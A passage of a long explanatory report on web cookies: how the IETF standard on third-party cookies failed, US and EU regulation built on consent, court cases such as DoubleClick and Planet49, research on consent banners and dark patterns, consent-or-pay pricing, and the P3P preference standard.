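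The group tried several fixes and settled on a separate header, Set-Cookie2, which older browsers would ignore. Some members had seen a year earlier that websites would have no reason to send a new header until enough browsers supported it, and that browser makers would have little reason to support a header no website sent. By July 1997 people on the mailing list were saying that neither Microsoft nor Netscape would implement the revised standard anyway.

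In August the group kept repeating the same arguments, so Kristol temporarily removed the privacy rules to let it agree on the technical part, which it did by February 1998. He then put the rules back, expecting objections, but nobody commented. Publication took more than two more years, largely because the IESG wanted stronger privacy guidance to accompany the text. The standard was published as RFC 2965 in October 2000, with the guidance in a companion document, RFC 2964. By then Kristol had worked on cookies for more than five years. The major browser makers largely ignored the new standard.

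### What the standard requires now

RFC 6265, which replaced RFC 2965 in April 2011, abandoned Set-Cookie2 and described cookies as browsers and servers actually used them. It warned about third-party cookies but left browser makers free to choose their own policy.

IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025) announced the approval of a revised cookie standard on 2 December 2025, though a copy dated November 2026 is still labelled a draft. The revision requires no particular treatment of third-party cookies. It recommends that browsers adopt a policy "as restrictive as compatibility constraints permit", and leaves browser makers to judge those constraints. It calls it "too early to declare consensus" on how to limit the harm to privacy, nearly three decades after RFC 2109 prescribed a method. A further draft from July 2026, meant to replace both documents, keeps the same recommendation. Its editors work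 for Apple and Google, so browser makers now write the standard.

Most browsers today do limit third-party cookies in some way, but those limits came from decisions by individual companies many years after RFC 2109.

### Was it the delay?

Kristol blamed delay for much of the failure. If the standard had appeared sooner, it would have faced fewer advertising networks, fewer online shops that had invested in the old cookies, and one important browser instead of two.

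This better explains why the new cookie format failed than why the default did. Browsers and websites had to change together to use the format, which became harder every month. In the article that the Taipei Times carried, Montulli complained that the new standard required "that you start over". The rule on third-party cookies didn't require that, because a browser could keep using Netscape's headers and refuse cookies from other domains. Netscape soon built a setting that did this, and EPIC mentioned in its letter of April 1997 that Navigator 4.0 would adopt part of the standard. But the setting was off unless users changed it.

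According to Linux Today's *Netscape Communicator JavaScript used to bypass cookie settings*, initial tests suggested that Microsoft's Internet Explorer 5.0 had no option to block third-party cookies. The article also reports that Netscape's option failed to block them when they arrived with a script instead of an image.

### Or the browser makers' customers?

Kristol also gives a commercial reason. Netscape and Microsoft were giving browsers away to win the market while selling server software to companies that ran websites. Those companies wanted advertising, and the advertising networks wanted to target it. Both browser makers were therefore unlikely to anger their server customers by restricting third-party cookies to protect people who used the browsers for free.

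Montulli's recollections support part of this. He told Kihn that Netscape had planned to give the browser away and sell servers, like "razors and razor blades". But businesses were willing to pay for the browser, and Netscape depended on that income until competition from Microsoft forced it to stop charging. So for a time, some of Netscape's paying customers were companies buying browsers for their staff, and those companies had no obvious reason to want third-party cookies. The commercial explanation therefore fits Microsoft better than Netscape in 1996 and 1997, although Netscape also sold servers.

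Both companies may also have believed their stated reasons. Goland argued that the default could hurt small websites that depended on advertising and so make the web less diverse. Montulli told Kihn years later that advertisers who lost cookies would move to techniques that users could neither see nor control. If he already thought so in the 1990s, he had a reason unrelated to server sales for leaving third-party cookies on.

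Even so, commercial interests explain more of what happened than delay does. They explain why Netscape added a setting, which cost its customers little as long as few people used it, but refused to change the default, which would have cost them a great deal. Kristol had expected browser makers to respect European views on privacy for all their users, and admitted he was wrong. He came to think that engineers could not resolve such conflicts with technology alone, and that the political process would have to resolve them.

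### Would a standard in mid-1996 have been obeyed?

If the IETF had published the text in July 1996, when it was essentially finished, DoubleClick would have been six months old and the networks would have had less to lose. But the standard would still have contained the fault that Holtman found only in October, so it would have needed a revision and probably a second round of argument.

Netscape also knew about the rule before it was published, because Montulli co-wrote it. In July 1996, Kristol noted that Netscape 3.0 already seemed to give users some of the notices the draft called for. Kihn reports that Montulli decided on his own that year that the browser would not block third-party cookies by default. Netscape was therefore adopting only the parts of the draft it wanted before there was a standard to follow, and earlier publication would probably not have changed its choice.

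An earlier standard might have succeeded through public pressure. The newspaper articles and the letter from privacy groups came after RFC 2109 appeared, when the networks could already say that their businesses depended on third-party cookies. In the summer of 1996, the same pressure would have fallen mainly on Netscape, which could by itself have changed the default for most of the web's users. But there was little yet to be angry about. Even in 1997, when reporters asked Kristol whether he knew of any violations of privacy, he said he did not.

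The surviving accounts are not enough to settle why the standard failed. Kihn does not say when in 1996 Montulli made his decision, or whether anyone at Netscape had discussed it with customers. Kristol inferred the companies' motives from outside, and neither his account nor Montulli's describes a customer asking for third-party cookies to stay on. No one can know how much tracking a stricter default would have prevented. Behlendorf thought in 1997 that it would be only "a small hurdle", and some companies later got around another hurdle, the deletion of their cookies, by restoring them from Flash storage.

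## How did regulators come to rely on consent?

By the time Kristol's revised standard appeared in October 2000, regulators in the United States and the European Union had been working on online privacy for several years. Both came to rely on the user's consent, but they started from different laws and meant different things by it. American officials settled for a notice and a chance to opt out. European legislators took much the same approach in 2002, then required the user's agreement in 2009.

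### The FTC and the advertising networks

The FTC had no law on cookies to enforce. It could act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a website that broke the promises in its own privacy policy, but it had much weaker grounds to act against a site that promised nothing. It began with a public workshop in June 1996 on what websites did with personal information and whether industry, technology or government should protect it. Another workshop in June 1997, three months after the advertisers' protest against RFC 2109, covered online privacy, junk email and companies that sell information about individuals.

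In 1998 the FTC summarized four principles from government reports going back to 1973. Companies should give notice before collecting personal information, offer people a choice about any use beyond the original one, let them see and contest their records, and keep the information secure. The principle of choice left open whether silence counted as agreement. The FTC gave industry two more years to apply these principles voluntarily. In May 2000 a majority of the commissioners decided that voluntary action had not been enough and asked Congress for a general law on online privacy.

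In spring 1999 officials invited the advertising networks to separate talks on self-regulation, and that November eight companies, including DoubleClick and Engage, announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). Few people knew what these companies did. Of the busier sites that let third parties set cookies, only 22% mentioned this in their privacy policies, and among the most popular sites 51% did. In one survey, 40% of computer users had heard of cookies and about 30% had a basic understanding of them. People who tried to opt out could still fail. CDT (2000), the Washington group behind the email campaign against DoubleClick's network, found that one company's opt-out link was broken and another's opt-out email address was faulty. A third company's advertised opt-out from profiling only stopped its marketing emails.

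Under the NAI's principles of July 2000, the user's choice depended on what the company wanted to do:

| What the company wants to do | What it must offer |
|---|---|
| Record future browsing under a number | Opt-out, with a notice in the website's privacy policy |
| Link future browsing to a name | Opt-out, with a prominent notice where people enter their details |
| Link past browsing to a name | Opt-in |
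| Apply a changed privacy policy to information it already has | Opt-in |

The FTC explained that companies had to ask first only if they wanted to use information in a way people could not have expected when it was collected. The principles also barred companies that had promised never to add names to browsing records from doing so. DoubleClick would therefore probably have had to keep names out of its older records. But it could have started a new, named record of the same person's browsing the next day, unless that person saw the notice and objected.

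The FTC praised the principles but also voted 4–1 to ask Congress for a law, which Congress did not pass. NAI members made up more than 90% of the network advertising business, but the FTC wanted a law because a voluntary code could not bind the rest, or websites that had no contract with a member. Commissioner Orson Swindle, who voted against, saw no market failure and complained that his colleagues could "neither define nor identify" the remaining 10%. Commissioner Thomas Leary wanted a law that dealt only with notice, because he expected the market to protect people once they knew about profiling. This assumed that people would read the notice, but for most profiling the NAI put it in the website's privacy policy. Leary also questioned whether people who refused profiling should have a right to the same benefits as those who accepted it, since they would be free-riding on the others.

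### Whose consent counted in the DoubleClick case

The United States had no general privacy law, so the people who sued DoubleClick had to rely on three federal statutes written for other problems. In March 2001 Judge Buchwald decided that none of them applied.

One was a 1986 law meant to stop hackers from reading stored messages. It allows access that a "user" of the service has authorized, provided the message was intended for that user. The plaintiffs argued that the user was the person at the computer. Buchwald replied that websites are users too, because they also use the internet. On her reading, a request for the article on knee surgery is a message to the news site, and the news site may let ads.example read it. The websites had hired DoubleClick to choose advertisements using this information, so they had consented.

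Buchwald had to address the number in the cookie separately because it never passes through the news site. She gave two reasons why DoubleClick's access to it did not violate the statute. First, the statute protects messages in "temporary, intermediate" storage, such as an email waiting for its recipient, but DoubleClick's cookies stayed on people's computers almost indefinitely. Second, the number was DoubleClick's own internal message, like the bar code on a magazine reply card, and she noted in support that virtually none of the plaintiffs knew the numbers existed. Her reasoning in DoubleClick's favor therefore relied on the features of the cookies that troubled critics most, their long life and their invisibility.

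The wiretapping statute permits interception if one party to a communication agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The websites had agreed, and DoubleClick's purpose was to make money from a business it had described openly in its patents and company filings. The computer fraud statute required a loss of at least $5,000. Buchwald refused to add up losses across millions of computers, and doubted that people lose anything of economic value when a company records their interests.

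The judge ruled that the website's consent was enough under the first two statutes, so the reader's consent was not required. She did not decide the state-law claims, including invasion of privacy, and noted that Congress was considering bills on the subject.

### The European rule, from browsers to websites

European regulators first tried to address cookies through the browser. *Invisible and Automatic Processing of Personal Data on the Internet* (1999) was a recommendation to software and hardware makers from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities. A 1995 directive required companies to tell people when they processed their personal data, but cookies worked without anyone noticing. The authorities wanted browsers to announce each cookie along with its contents, purpose and lifetime. They also wrote, "Cookies should, by default, not be sent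 or stored."

This was stricter than RFC 2109, which let browsers accept first-party cookies by default, although the authorities seem to have been thinking mainly of information that outlasts a session. Browser makers had no duty to comply. Browsers also could not have done everything the authorities wanted without help from websites, because a cookie's value is a string that browsers cannot interpret. RFC 2109 let servers add a comment stating what a cookie was for, but did not require one.

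EU legislators regulated whoever stored or read information on a user's device. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a directive in 2000 that had no provision on cookies, according to Tomíšek's *Cookies and EU Law*. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), included one in Article 5(3). Companies could store information on a user's device, or read information already there, only if the user received clear and comprehensive information and could refuse. The preamble treats the device as part of the user's private sphere and lists web bugs and hidden identifiers as possible intrusions. It also calls cookies "a legitimate and useful tool" and lets websites reserve some content for visitors who accept them.

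This was an opt-out, like most of the NAI's rules, but governments had to write it into national law. Each website also had to inform its own visitors, whereas the authorities in 1999 had wanted the browser to do this for every site. The directive barred governments from requiring technical features that could keep equipment off the market, which probably discouraged any one country from prescribing browsers' default settings.

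In November 2009 the EU replaced the right to refuse with a requirement that the user has "given his or her consent" after receiving the same information. The final text left out the word "prior" and moved a reference to browser settings from the article to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. Under the recital, which Pinsent Masons' *Changes to cookie laws* reproduces, users may express consent through "the appropriate settings of a browser or other application" where this is "technically possible and effective". Confusingly, the recital still mentions the right to refuse, which the article had dropped.

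Advertisers concluded that little had changed. The trade association IAB Europe said the EU had "kept the existing opt-out regime for cookies" (Research Live, *IAB Europe says nothing to fear from EU cookie rules*). Google's privacy counsel, Fleischer, agreed in *New rules for cookies in Europe* (2010) and extended the argument to Flash cookies, because users could control them through a separate panel. The lawyer Struan Robertson disagreed. In The Register's *Advertisers say new cookie law met by browser settings* (2009), he argued that recitals matter less than articles, and that a law requiring users to be informed before they consent requires prior consent even if it doesn't use the word "prior".

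The data protection authorities took his side in 2010. The Article 29 Working Party did not dispute that behavioural advertising might bring economic benefits, but insisted that it must respect people's rights. Out-Law News' *Cookie consent can't be implied from browser settings, say privacy watchdogs* reports that the Working Party conceded that a user could cover thousands of websites by consenting once to an advertising network.

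Robertson and the authorities had the better argument. A browser setting shows what a user wants only if the user chose it, and the common browsers accepted cookies by default. Treating that default as consent would have effectively restored the old rule. Some governments nevertheless let websites infer consent, for example from browser settings. According to *Cookie 'consent' rule* (2015), by the law firm Fieldfisher, 27 of the 31 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted the requirement by April 2015. Its table distinguishes countries that demanded explicit consent in advance from those that did not.

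### What "strictly necessary" covers

Some cookies need no consent. The European Court of Justice's *Planet49* (2019) quotes the current form of this exception. A company may store or read information without consent if the "sole purpose" is to transmit a communication over an electronic communications network, or if doing so is "strictly necessary" to provide an "information society service" that the user has "explicitly requested". An information society service is broadly an online service, such as a shop or news site.

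When the coyote adds a rocket launcher to his basket, he explicitly requests a service. HTTP is stateless, so the shop needs some way to remember his choice. The PART_NUMBER cookie is strictly necessary for this, so the shop may set it without his consent. But the exception covers only what the basket needs. If the shop also reads the cookie to build a profile of his tastes, it needs his consent. It would also struggle to justify keeping the cookie for years after he has bought the launcher.

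The cookie from ads.example does not qualify. The browser can fetch the advertisement without it, so the cookie isn't there to transmit a communication. The reader asked for an article on knee surgery, and the news site can supply that without giving the browser an identifier. The exception concerns what is necessary to provide the service, not to finance it, so the cookie falls outside it even if advertising pays for the article. Moreover, ads.example could show an advertisement without recognizing the reader.

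The rule applies when ads.example stores the number 7f3a91 on Monday and again when it reads the number on Wednesday, though one properly informed consent could cover both. In practice the news site has to ask for consent, because the reader has no other contact with ads.example. The site also has to keep ads.example from setting the cookie until the reader has answered.

A cookie that only counts a site's visitors also fails the test. The owner may find the count useful, but readers can get their articles without it.

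### Planet49 and the pre-ticked box

The cookie rule takes its definition of consent from data protection law. Under the 1995 directive, consent was a freely given, specific and informed indication of a person's wishes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced that directive in May 2018, also requires the indication to be unambiguous and given by a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Its preamble excludes "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity".

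Planet49, a German online gaming company, ran a prize lottery in 2013. Entrants gave their names and addresses and then saw two boxes. To enter, they had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them with offers. A link led to a list of 57 companies, each with an "Unsubscribe" link. If an entrant did not remove enough of them, Planet49 would choose up to 30 itself. The second box, which was already ticked, allowed Planet49 to set cookies that would record what the entrant did on advertisers' websites. People could untick it and still enter.

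A federation of German consumer organizations sued, and the German courts referred the case to the European Court of Justice. In October 2019 the Court ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, because consent requires an action and someone who leaves a tick in place may never have noticed it. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count either, because consent must relate specifically to the cookies. The Court also pointed to the 2009 change, which suggested that companies could no longer presume consent.

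The Court found that pre-ticked boxes were already invalid under the 1995 definition of consent, and the stricter GDPR only confirmed this. The Court did not rule on browser settings, but its reasoning leaves little room for the advertisers' reading of 2009, on which companies had been able to rely for almost ten years.

The Court also ruled that the cookie rule applies even if the information on the device is not personal data, because the rule protects the device itself. It said websites must tell users how long the cookies will operate and whether third parties can access them. The Court did not decide whether consent is freely given when a company makes it a condition of entry, as Planet49 did with the first box, because the German court had not asked.

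### The replacement that never passed

In January 2017 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with an ePrivacy Regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state. Websites would no longer have needed consent to count their own visitors. Article 10 would have revived part of the 1999 recommendation by requiring browsers to offer a setting that stopped third parties from storing information, and to ask users to choose their privacy settings on installation.

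The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both had to agree. Parliament adopted its position in October 2017, calling for stronger protection, including private settings by default. The Council did not adopt its own until February 2021. Its presidency passes to another country every six months, and successive presidencies rewrote the text. One of these drafts is the Council of the European Union's *Regulation on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (March 2020). Croatia proposed in early 2020 that companies could store some information without consent if they had a "legitimate interest", and Germany removed this later that year. The governments also deleted Article 10, and another Council draft removed the remaining references to makers of communications software.

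Negotiations between the two institutions began in 2021 and stalled. Besides cookies, they disagreed about how long telephone and internet companies might have to keep records for the police. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated. Governments that wanted looser rules and members of Parliament who wanted stricter ones could each block the other, so the 2009 rule survived, although hardly anyone was satisfied with it. In November 2025 the Commission tried again, proposing to add Articles 88a and 88b to the GDPR.

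The United Kingdom kept the EU's rule after leaving, then changed it independently. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds exceptions to the consent requirement for statistics that help improve a website, for adapting a site's appearance or functions to the user's preferences, and for locating someone who has asked for emergency help. It also lists examples of what is strictly necessary, such as preventing fraud, logging users in and remembering what they have selected, which covers shopping baskets. For statistics and appearance, websites must still inform users and give them a simple, free way to object. This resembles the EU's 2002 rule, but it applies only to purposes that British legislators considered low-risk, and advertising cookies still need consent.

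### Three people who can consent

Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *The Character of Consent* that the disputes over cookies come from confusion about who is consenting. She describes three figures, each from a different area of law. The data subject comes from data protection law, which began with the computers that welfare offices, insurers and lenders used in the 1960s. Most people never saw those machines, so asking for their consent made little sense, and the law relied on fair processing instead. The anonymous user comes from the law on post, telegraph and telephone, which generally required users' consent before anyone intercepted their messages. The privacy consumer is an American figure of the 1990s who is supposed to choose the right service. Jones told Zahner, in *How the Web Remembers*, that confusing the three "has led to a lot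 of mischief".

The court cases support her. Buchwald's decision depended on counting websites as "users", which let their consent replace the reader's. In *Planet49*, consumer organizations sued under German law on unfair contract terms and unfair competition, but the rule at issue came from communications law, and the Court took its definition of consent from data protection law.

A simpler explanation is that the cookie rule regulates storage on a device, while most of the harm comes from what companies do with the data. Unlike Jones's argument, this explains why a website would still have to ask before setting a harmless cookie that counts visitors, even if everyone agreed on who was consenting. It also explains why the rule does not cover the records that two advertising companies exchange between their own servers after cookie syncing.

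But the simpler explanation fits the cookie rule better than it fits European law as a whole. The 1995 directive and then the GDPR also regulated the use of personal data, so a company with consent to store a cookie still needs a legal basis for the profile it builds. Rules on use are harder to enforce than rules on storage. Anyone can watch a browser receive a cookie, as Soltani and his colleagues did, but they could not check what KISSmetrics did with its numbers on its own servers.

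The simpler explanation works better for Europe, where people have to answer questions about cookies that hardly matter. Jones explains more about the United States, where the reader's consent was not required at all. The two accounts differ less in their remedies than in their diagnoses. Jones wants stronger protection for data subjects and anonymous users, and protecting data subjects largely means limiting how others may use the data.

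## Do consent banners record a real choice?

European law requires the news site to get the reader's agreement before ads.example stores its cookie. The site usually leaves this to a program that shows the banner, stores the answer and passes it on to advertising companies. The answer depends heavily on the banner's design and does not always reach the companies that are supposed to act on it.

### From the click to the advertiser

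The industry calls such a program a consent management platform. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how the common ones work. When a page loads, the platform checks the browser for an answer from an earlier visit. If it finds none, or the old answer has expired, it shows the banner, records the response and passes it to the advertising software on the page.

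That software may serve hundreds of companies, so the industry agreed on compact codes for the answer, called consent strings. The main European standard is the Transparency and Consent Framework of IAB Europe, the trade association that had read the 2009 directive as an opt-out. Its string records the user's answer for each purpose and each company. An early string for California, where people can opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, has only four characters and is easier to read. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, explain the format. The string "1YYN" breaks down like this:

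| Character | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Version 1 of the format |
| Y | The site told the user about the right to opt out |
| Y | The user has opted out |
| N | The site does not take part in a (now defunct) industry agreement on service providers |

A script on the page gets the string by calling a function that the platform provides, and can attach it to its requests. Suppose the person reading about knee surgery lives in California and has opted out. The request for the advertisement might look like this:

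```
GET /banner?slot=17&us_privacy=1YYN HTTP/1.1
Host: ads.example
Cookie: id=7f3a91
```

The request contains both the refusal and the identifying number, so it is up to ads.example to ignore the number. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls this arrangement a "fundamental design flaw" of online advertising. A platform can avoid it by holding back the advertising scripts until the user agrees, as European law in effect requires, but only if the site sets up the platform correctly.

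Aziz and Wilson tested whether these strings reach advertisers. Between August and November 2025 they visited each of 7,896 popular websites four times from California, once without opting out and three times while opting out in different ways. 82.7% of the advertisers never received a string in either of the two formats they studied. Each method of opting out only slightly reduced the advertising material that pages loaded, including tracking pixels. Californian sites are allowed to share data until someone objects, so these numbers do not measure European banners. But European strings also depend on each company in the chain to pass them on and obey them.

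### Position, ticks and a missing button

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments on a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019, before the *Planet49* ruling. Each of 82,890 visitors saw one version of a banner. The researchers did not ask visitors to consent to the study, because they expected most to ignore the request.

In the first experiment, 14,135 visitors saw the same banner, with equal buttons for accepting and declining, in one of six positions. When the banner was in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors responded to it. When it was a bar across the top of the page, a common position in practice, 2.9% did. This is probably because a box at the bottom covers the text people came to read, while a bar at the top covers only the site's logo.

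The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, compared nine designs. One listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, each with its own box. When the boxes were already ticked, 83.55% of the 1,380 people who responded accepted everything. When they were empty, only two of 1,239 did (0.16%). Cookiebot, a company that sells a consent platform, let the researchers compare these results with about three million responses from 2,000 websites. On those sites, 98.84% accepted with ticked boxes and 5.59% with empty ones. Most people evidently left the boxes as they found them.

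Changing the wording in the third experiment made little difference. A follow-up survey helps explain the clicks, though only 110 people answered it. Of the 61 who had clicked on the banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them. In answer to another question, 28 of 94 respondents said they expected to lose access to the site if they declined.

Nouwens and colleagues examined a different design choice, leaving the "reject all" button off the first screen. They recruited 40 people in the United States, where real European banners would not interfere, and gave them a browser extension that added a consent pop-up to every fourth page they visited. Each participant saw eight designs, four times each. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. In 93.1% of cases people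 never went past the first screen, so few would see a "reject all" button on the second.

The participants were young and mostly students, and some came from one researcher's social circle. They had also received an email explaining how the pop-ups worked. That is a weak basis for an exact figure, but other research supports the finding. *SoK* (2023), a review of studies on privacy rules, estimates that removing the button has an effect of 20 to 30 points. It also reports that people who face pre-selected options remember less of what they agreed to and regret it more. The regret matters because a change in the acceptance rate alone cannot show which rate is closer to what people want.

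### Agreement that nobody gave

Some sites also record consent that the user never gave. Nouwens and colleagues summarize an audit by Matte, Bielova and Santos, who checked what consent platforms sent to advertisers. Of 1,426 sites, 12.3% sent a signal of consent before the user had made any choice. The published version of the audit, from 2020, gives a somewhat lower count of 141 sites. The researchers then examined 560 sites more closely and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. Some sites stored agreement after the user had refused.

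Later audits found similar problems. According to *control your cookies* (2024), by ACIL at the University of Amsterdam, 32% of the websites in one study never asked European visitors for consent, 56% had no reject button, and some used tracking cookies after a refusal. Aziz and Wilson cite European studies in which between 40% and 92% of sites set tracking cookies before people agreed. The range is wide because the studies sampled different parts of the web. Tests for ignored refusals also vary in strictness. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) classifies a refusal as non-functional if the site still sets cookies afterwards. This test could also catch harmless cookies, such as one that remembers the refusal.

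*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of the banners themselves, examined 254,148 websites in 31 countries. Two thirds of the sites had a banner. On the first screen, 88% of the banners had an accept button but only 45% had a way to refuse. More than a quarter of the refuse buttons had labels such as "accept necessary", which a hurried reader could easily misunderstand. Only 15% of banners met the researchers' minimum standard of equally prominent accept and refuse buttons, access to more detailed choices, and no pre-ticked boxes. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of the top 500 German websites in which 86% of those with a reject option still used visual design to encourage acceptance.

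### Do only 3 to 10 percent of people want tracking?

noyb, a campaign group in Vienna, claims that only around 3 to 10% of people want to be tracked online, while banners achieve consent rates of up to 90%. It gives no source for either figure there. Its web page on cookie banners attributes the 3% to "industry statistics". noyb's *Pay or Okay Report* (2025) does name its sources, but they produce a different range, from 0.16% to 7%. These are the likely origins of the numbers:

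| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Utz and colleagues | Responses that accepted everything when all boxes were empty |
| About 3% | A 2017 study of 300 people, cited by Utz and colleagues | Willingness to accept marketing cookies |
| 5.59% | Cookiebot's records | Responses that accepted everything when all boxes were empty |
| 7% | A 2019 Gallup survey | Users in favour of Facebook collecting their data across the internet for advertising |
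| 65–85% | The head of Contentpass, which sells subscriptions to avoid tracking | Acceptance on ordinary banners |
| Over 90% | Quantcast, which sold a consent platform, cited by Nouwens and colleagues (2020) | Consent among a billion users |

None of the low figures reaches 10%. Quantcast's number may be the source of the 90%, but noyb does not confirm it.

The two ends of the claim are not comparable. The 0.16% and 5.59% come from banners with empty boxes, where agreeing took extra clicks. They measure what people want no better than the 83.55% from pre-ticked boxes, because most people left the default alone in both cases. When Utz and colleagues offered two equal buttons, more visitors accepted than declined, but some may have accepted only to get rid of the banner, so that result doesn't measure what people want either. The 3% and 7% come closer to measuring it, but one covers 300 people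 and the other only Facebook.

A fairer comparison changes only the banner. Removing the refuse button then raises the consent rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, a large effect but much smaller than the gap noyb describes. Banners collect agreement from many people who would have refused if refusing had been as easy. It is still unknown how many people want tracking, and the number probably depends on the site and on what they get in return.

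### Did fines make it easier to refuse?

In January 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines against Google and Facebook because people could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that Google's fine was €150 million. Facebook's was €60 million. That April, Google announced a new banner, which it introduced across the EU. In September 2025, the CNIL fined Google another €325 million, partly for steering people towards cookies for personalized advertising when they opened a Google account. It also fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly for setting cookies before visitors answered the banner and after they refused.

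Refusing cookies became easier between 2018 and 2024. For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 European websites. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with both accept and reject options rose from 2.94% (73 sites) in September 2018 to 30.66% (760 sites) in September 2024. The rise was fastest in 2022 and 2024. The archives missed many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

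The timing in France suggests that the first fines helped. By March 2022, 16% more French sites in the sample offered a way to refuse, and another 22% did by September. No similar jump followed the CNIL's recommendations in 2020 or the end of its grace period in March 2021. Across countries, Dimova and colleagues also found more reject buttons where authorities had brought more cases (a correlation of 0.42) or published guidance (0.62). Vincent Toubiana, a co-author, works for the CNIL.

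In their 2025 survey, Nouwens and colleagues found little evidence that guidance or fines had made a difference. Slovakia had neither, yet its banners were among the most compliant. But a comparison between countries could easily miss the effect of a fine on Google, because Google changed its banner everywhere and website owners in Slovakia could read about the fine too. The rise over time is better evidence, though it can't separate the effect of the CNIL's fines from that of other pressure. In May 2021, for example, noyb filed complaints against 500 websites that used OneTrust's platform, and by August 42% of them had fixed the problems.

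The two groups also disagree about whom regulators should target. Three companies supply over a third of the consent platforms in the 2025 survey, and differences between platforms explain 18% of the variation in compliance. Nouwens and colleagues therefore think regulators could reach many sites at once through the platforms. Dimova and colleagues found that the platforms had done little to improve banners and that most improvements came from website owners. That may be because the authorities had been fining website owners rather than platforms. If the platforms could have changed their customers' banners but chose not to, the case for regulating them directly is stronger.

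### Who is responsible for the string?

Regulators doubted the IAB's framework from early on. Utz and colleagues mention a French decision of October 2018 that criticized the framework for having no way to verify consent. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000. It considered the consent string to be personal data and IAB Europe to be partly responsible for it. IAB Europe replied that it only wrote the standard, and it appealed.

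The Belgian court hearing the appeal referred the case to the European Court of Justice. In March 2024 the Court ruled that a string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also treated IAB Europe as a joint controller, meaning that it shares legal responsibility for recording people's preferences in the string. This responsibility does not automatically extend to what advertisers later do with the data. In May 2025 the Belgian court annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds, but it reached the same conclusions about the string and upheld the fine.

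The body that designs a consent system can therefore be liable for it even if it never sees a user's data. But the rulings do little about the problem that Aziz and Wilson measured, since a company can still ignore a refusal or never receive it.

### Paying to refuse

Publishers argue that banners pay for journalism. In *Digital Omnibus*, a position paper on the EU's latest reform plans, the German media group Bertelsmann writes that consent rates directly affect its ability to finance editorial work. Banners may also have made people more aware of tracking, which only a minority of computer users understood in 2000, but the evidence for that benefit is thin. *Senseful Consense* cites a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, in which 76% found cookie banners annoying and 34% considered cookie settings important, though many admitted that they did not understand them.

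Some publishers now require readers to either accept tracking or buy a subscription, an arrangement known as "consent or pay". The Austrian newspaper Der Standard introduced the first such banner, and the Austrian authority dismissed a complaint about it in 2018. Facebook and Instagram adopted the arrangement in 2023. The 2025 survey found pay buttons on only 0.24% of banners, and on 2.28% in Germany.

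About 99% of people accept tracking when refusal costs money. noyb's report takes its estimates of the effect on revenue from a 2024 study by Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues. For a site with a million users, the monthly figures are:

| Users' choice | Ordinary banner | Consent or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accept tracking | 800,000 × €0.24 = €192,000 | 990,000 × €0.24 = €237,600 |
| Refuse for free | 200,000 × €0.20 = €40,000 | Not available |
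| Pay | Not available | 10,000 × €3.24 = €32,400 |
| Total | €232,000 | €270,000 |

noyb argues that the extra income comes mainly from more tracking, but these numbers show otherwise. The 190,000 people who switch from refusing to accepting bring in 4 cents more each, or €7,600. The 10,000 who pay account for the other €30,400. Tracking contributes most of the gain only if far fewer people pay, as in noyb's alternative calculation, where 0.1% do.

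The same numbers weaken the publishers' case. A site still earns 20 cents instead of 24 from a user who refuses, because it can show advertisements that don't rely on tracking. Even if everyone refused, the site would lose only about a sixth of this income. noyb estimates that advertising based on personal data provides at most about 5% of the press's revenue, and concludes that consent or pay would raise total revenue by less than 1%. But these figures are averages, and a site with no subscribers or print edition depends far more on advertising.

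The subscription in this example costs more than 13 times what the site earns by tracking someone, so it does much more than replace lost income. Someone who accepts tracking to save €3.24 a month has made a choice of a kind, but European law also requires that people be able to refuse without suffering for it. In July 2023 the European Court of Justice allowed for an alternative to tracking "if necessary for an appropriate fee", but did not say what fee would be appropriate. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in 2024 that large platforms generally cannot make users choose only between paying and being tracked. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued over that opinion.

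The Board's opinion did not cover smaller publishers, and in December 2025 the Board was still preparing broader guidelines. That month noyb published a study it had commissioned, and said in the headline that users prefer a third option without tracking. The estimates above suggest that offering this option free, with untargeted advertisements, would cost a publisher about 4 cents per user each month.

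## Why has no single browser setting replaced the banners?

A browser sends its user's preferred language to every site it contacts. In principle it could send a choice about tracking in the same way, so that the user would have to choose only once, and engineers have been trying to arrange this since 1997. A browser can block cookies on its own, but a preference signal works only if the sites that receive it act on it.

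### P3P

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) finished P3P in April 2002, after five years of work. In this system the browser sent nothing new. Each site described its own practices in a standard code, and the browser compared the description with the user's settings before accepting a cookie. A short version of the description travelled with the cookie. The advertising company from the earlier example might have sent this:

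```
HTTP/1.0 200 OK
Set-Cookie: id=7f3a91; path=/
P3P: CP="NOI PSA OUR IND UNI NAV"
```

According to these codes, ads.example holds no data on identified people (NOI), studies users under pseudonyms (PSA), shares data only with its own agents (OUR) and keeps its records indefinitely (IND). The last two codes stand for unique identifiers and browsing data.

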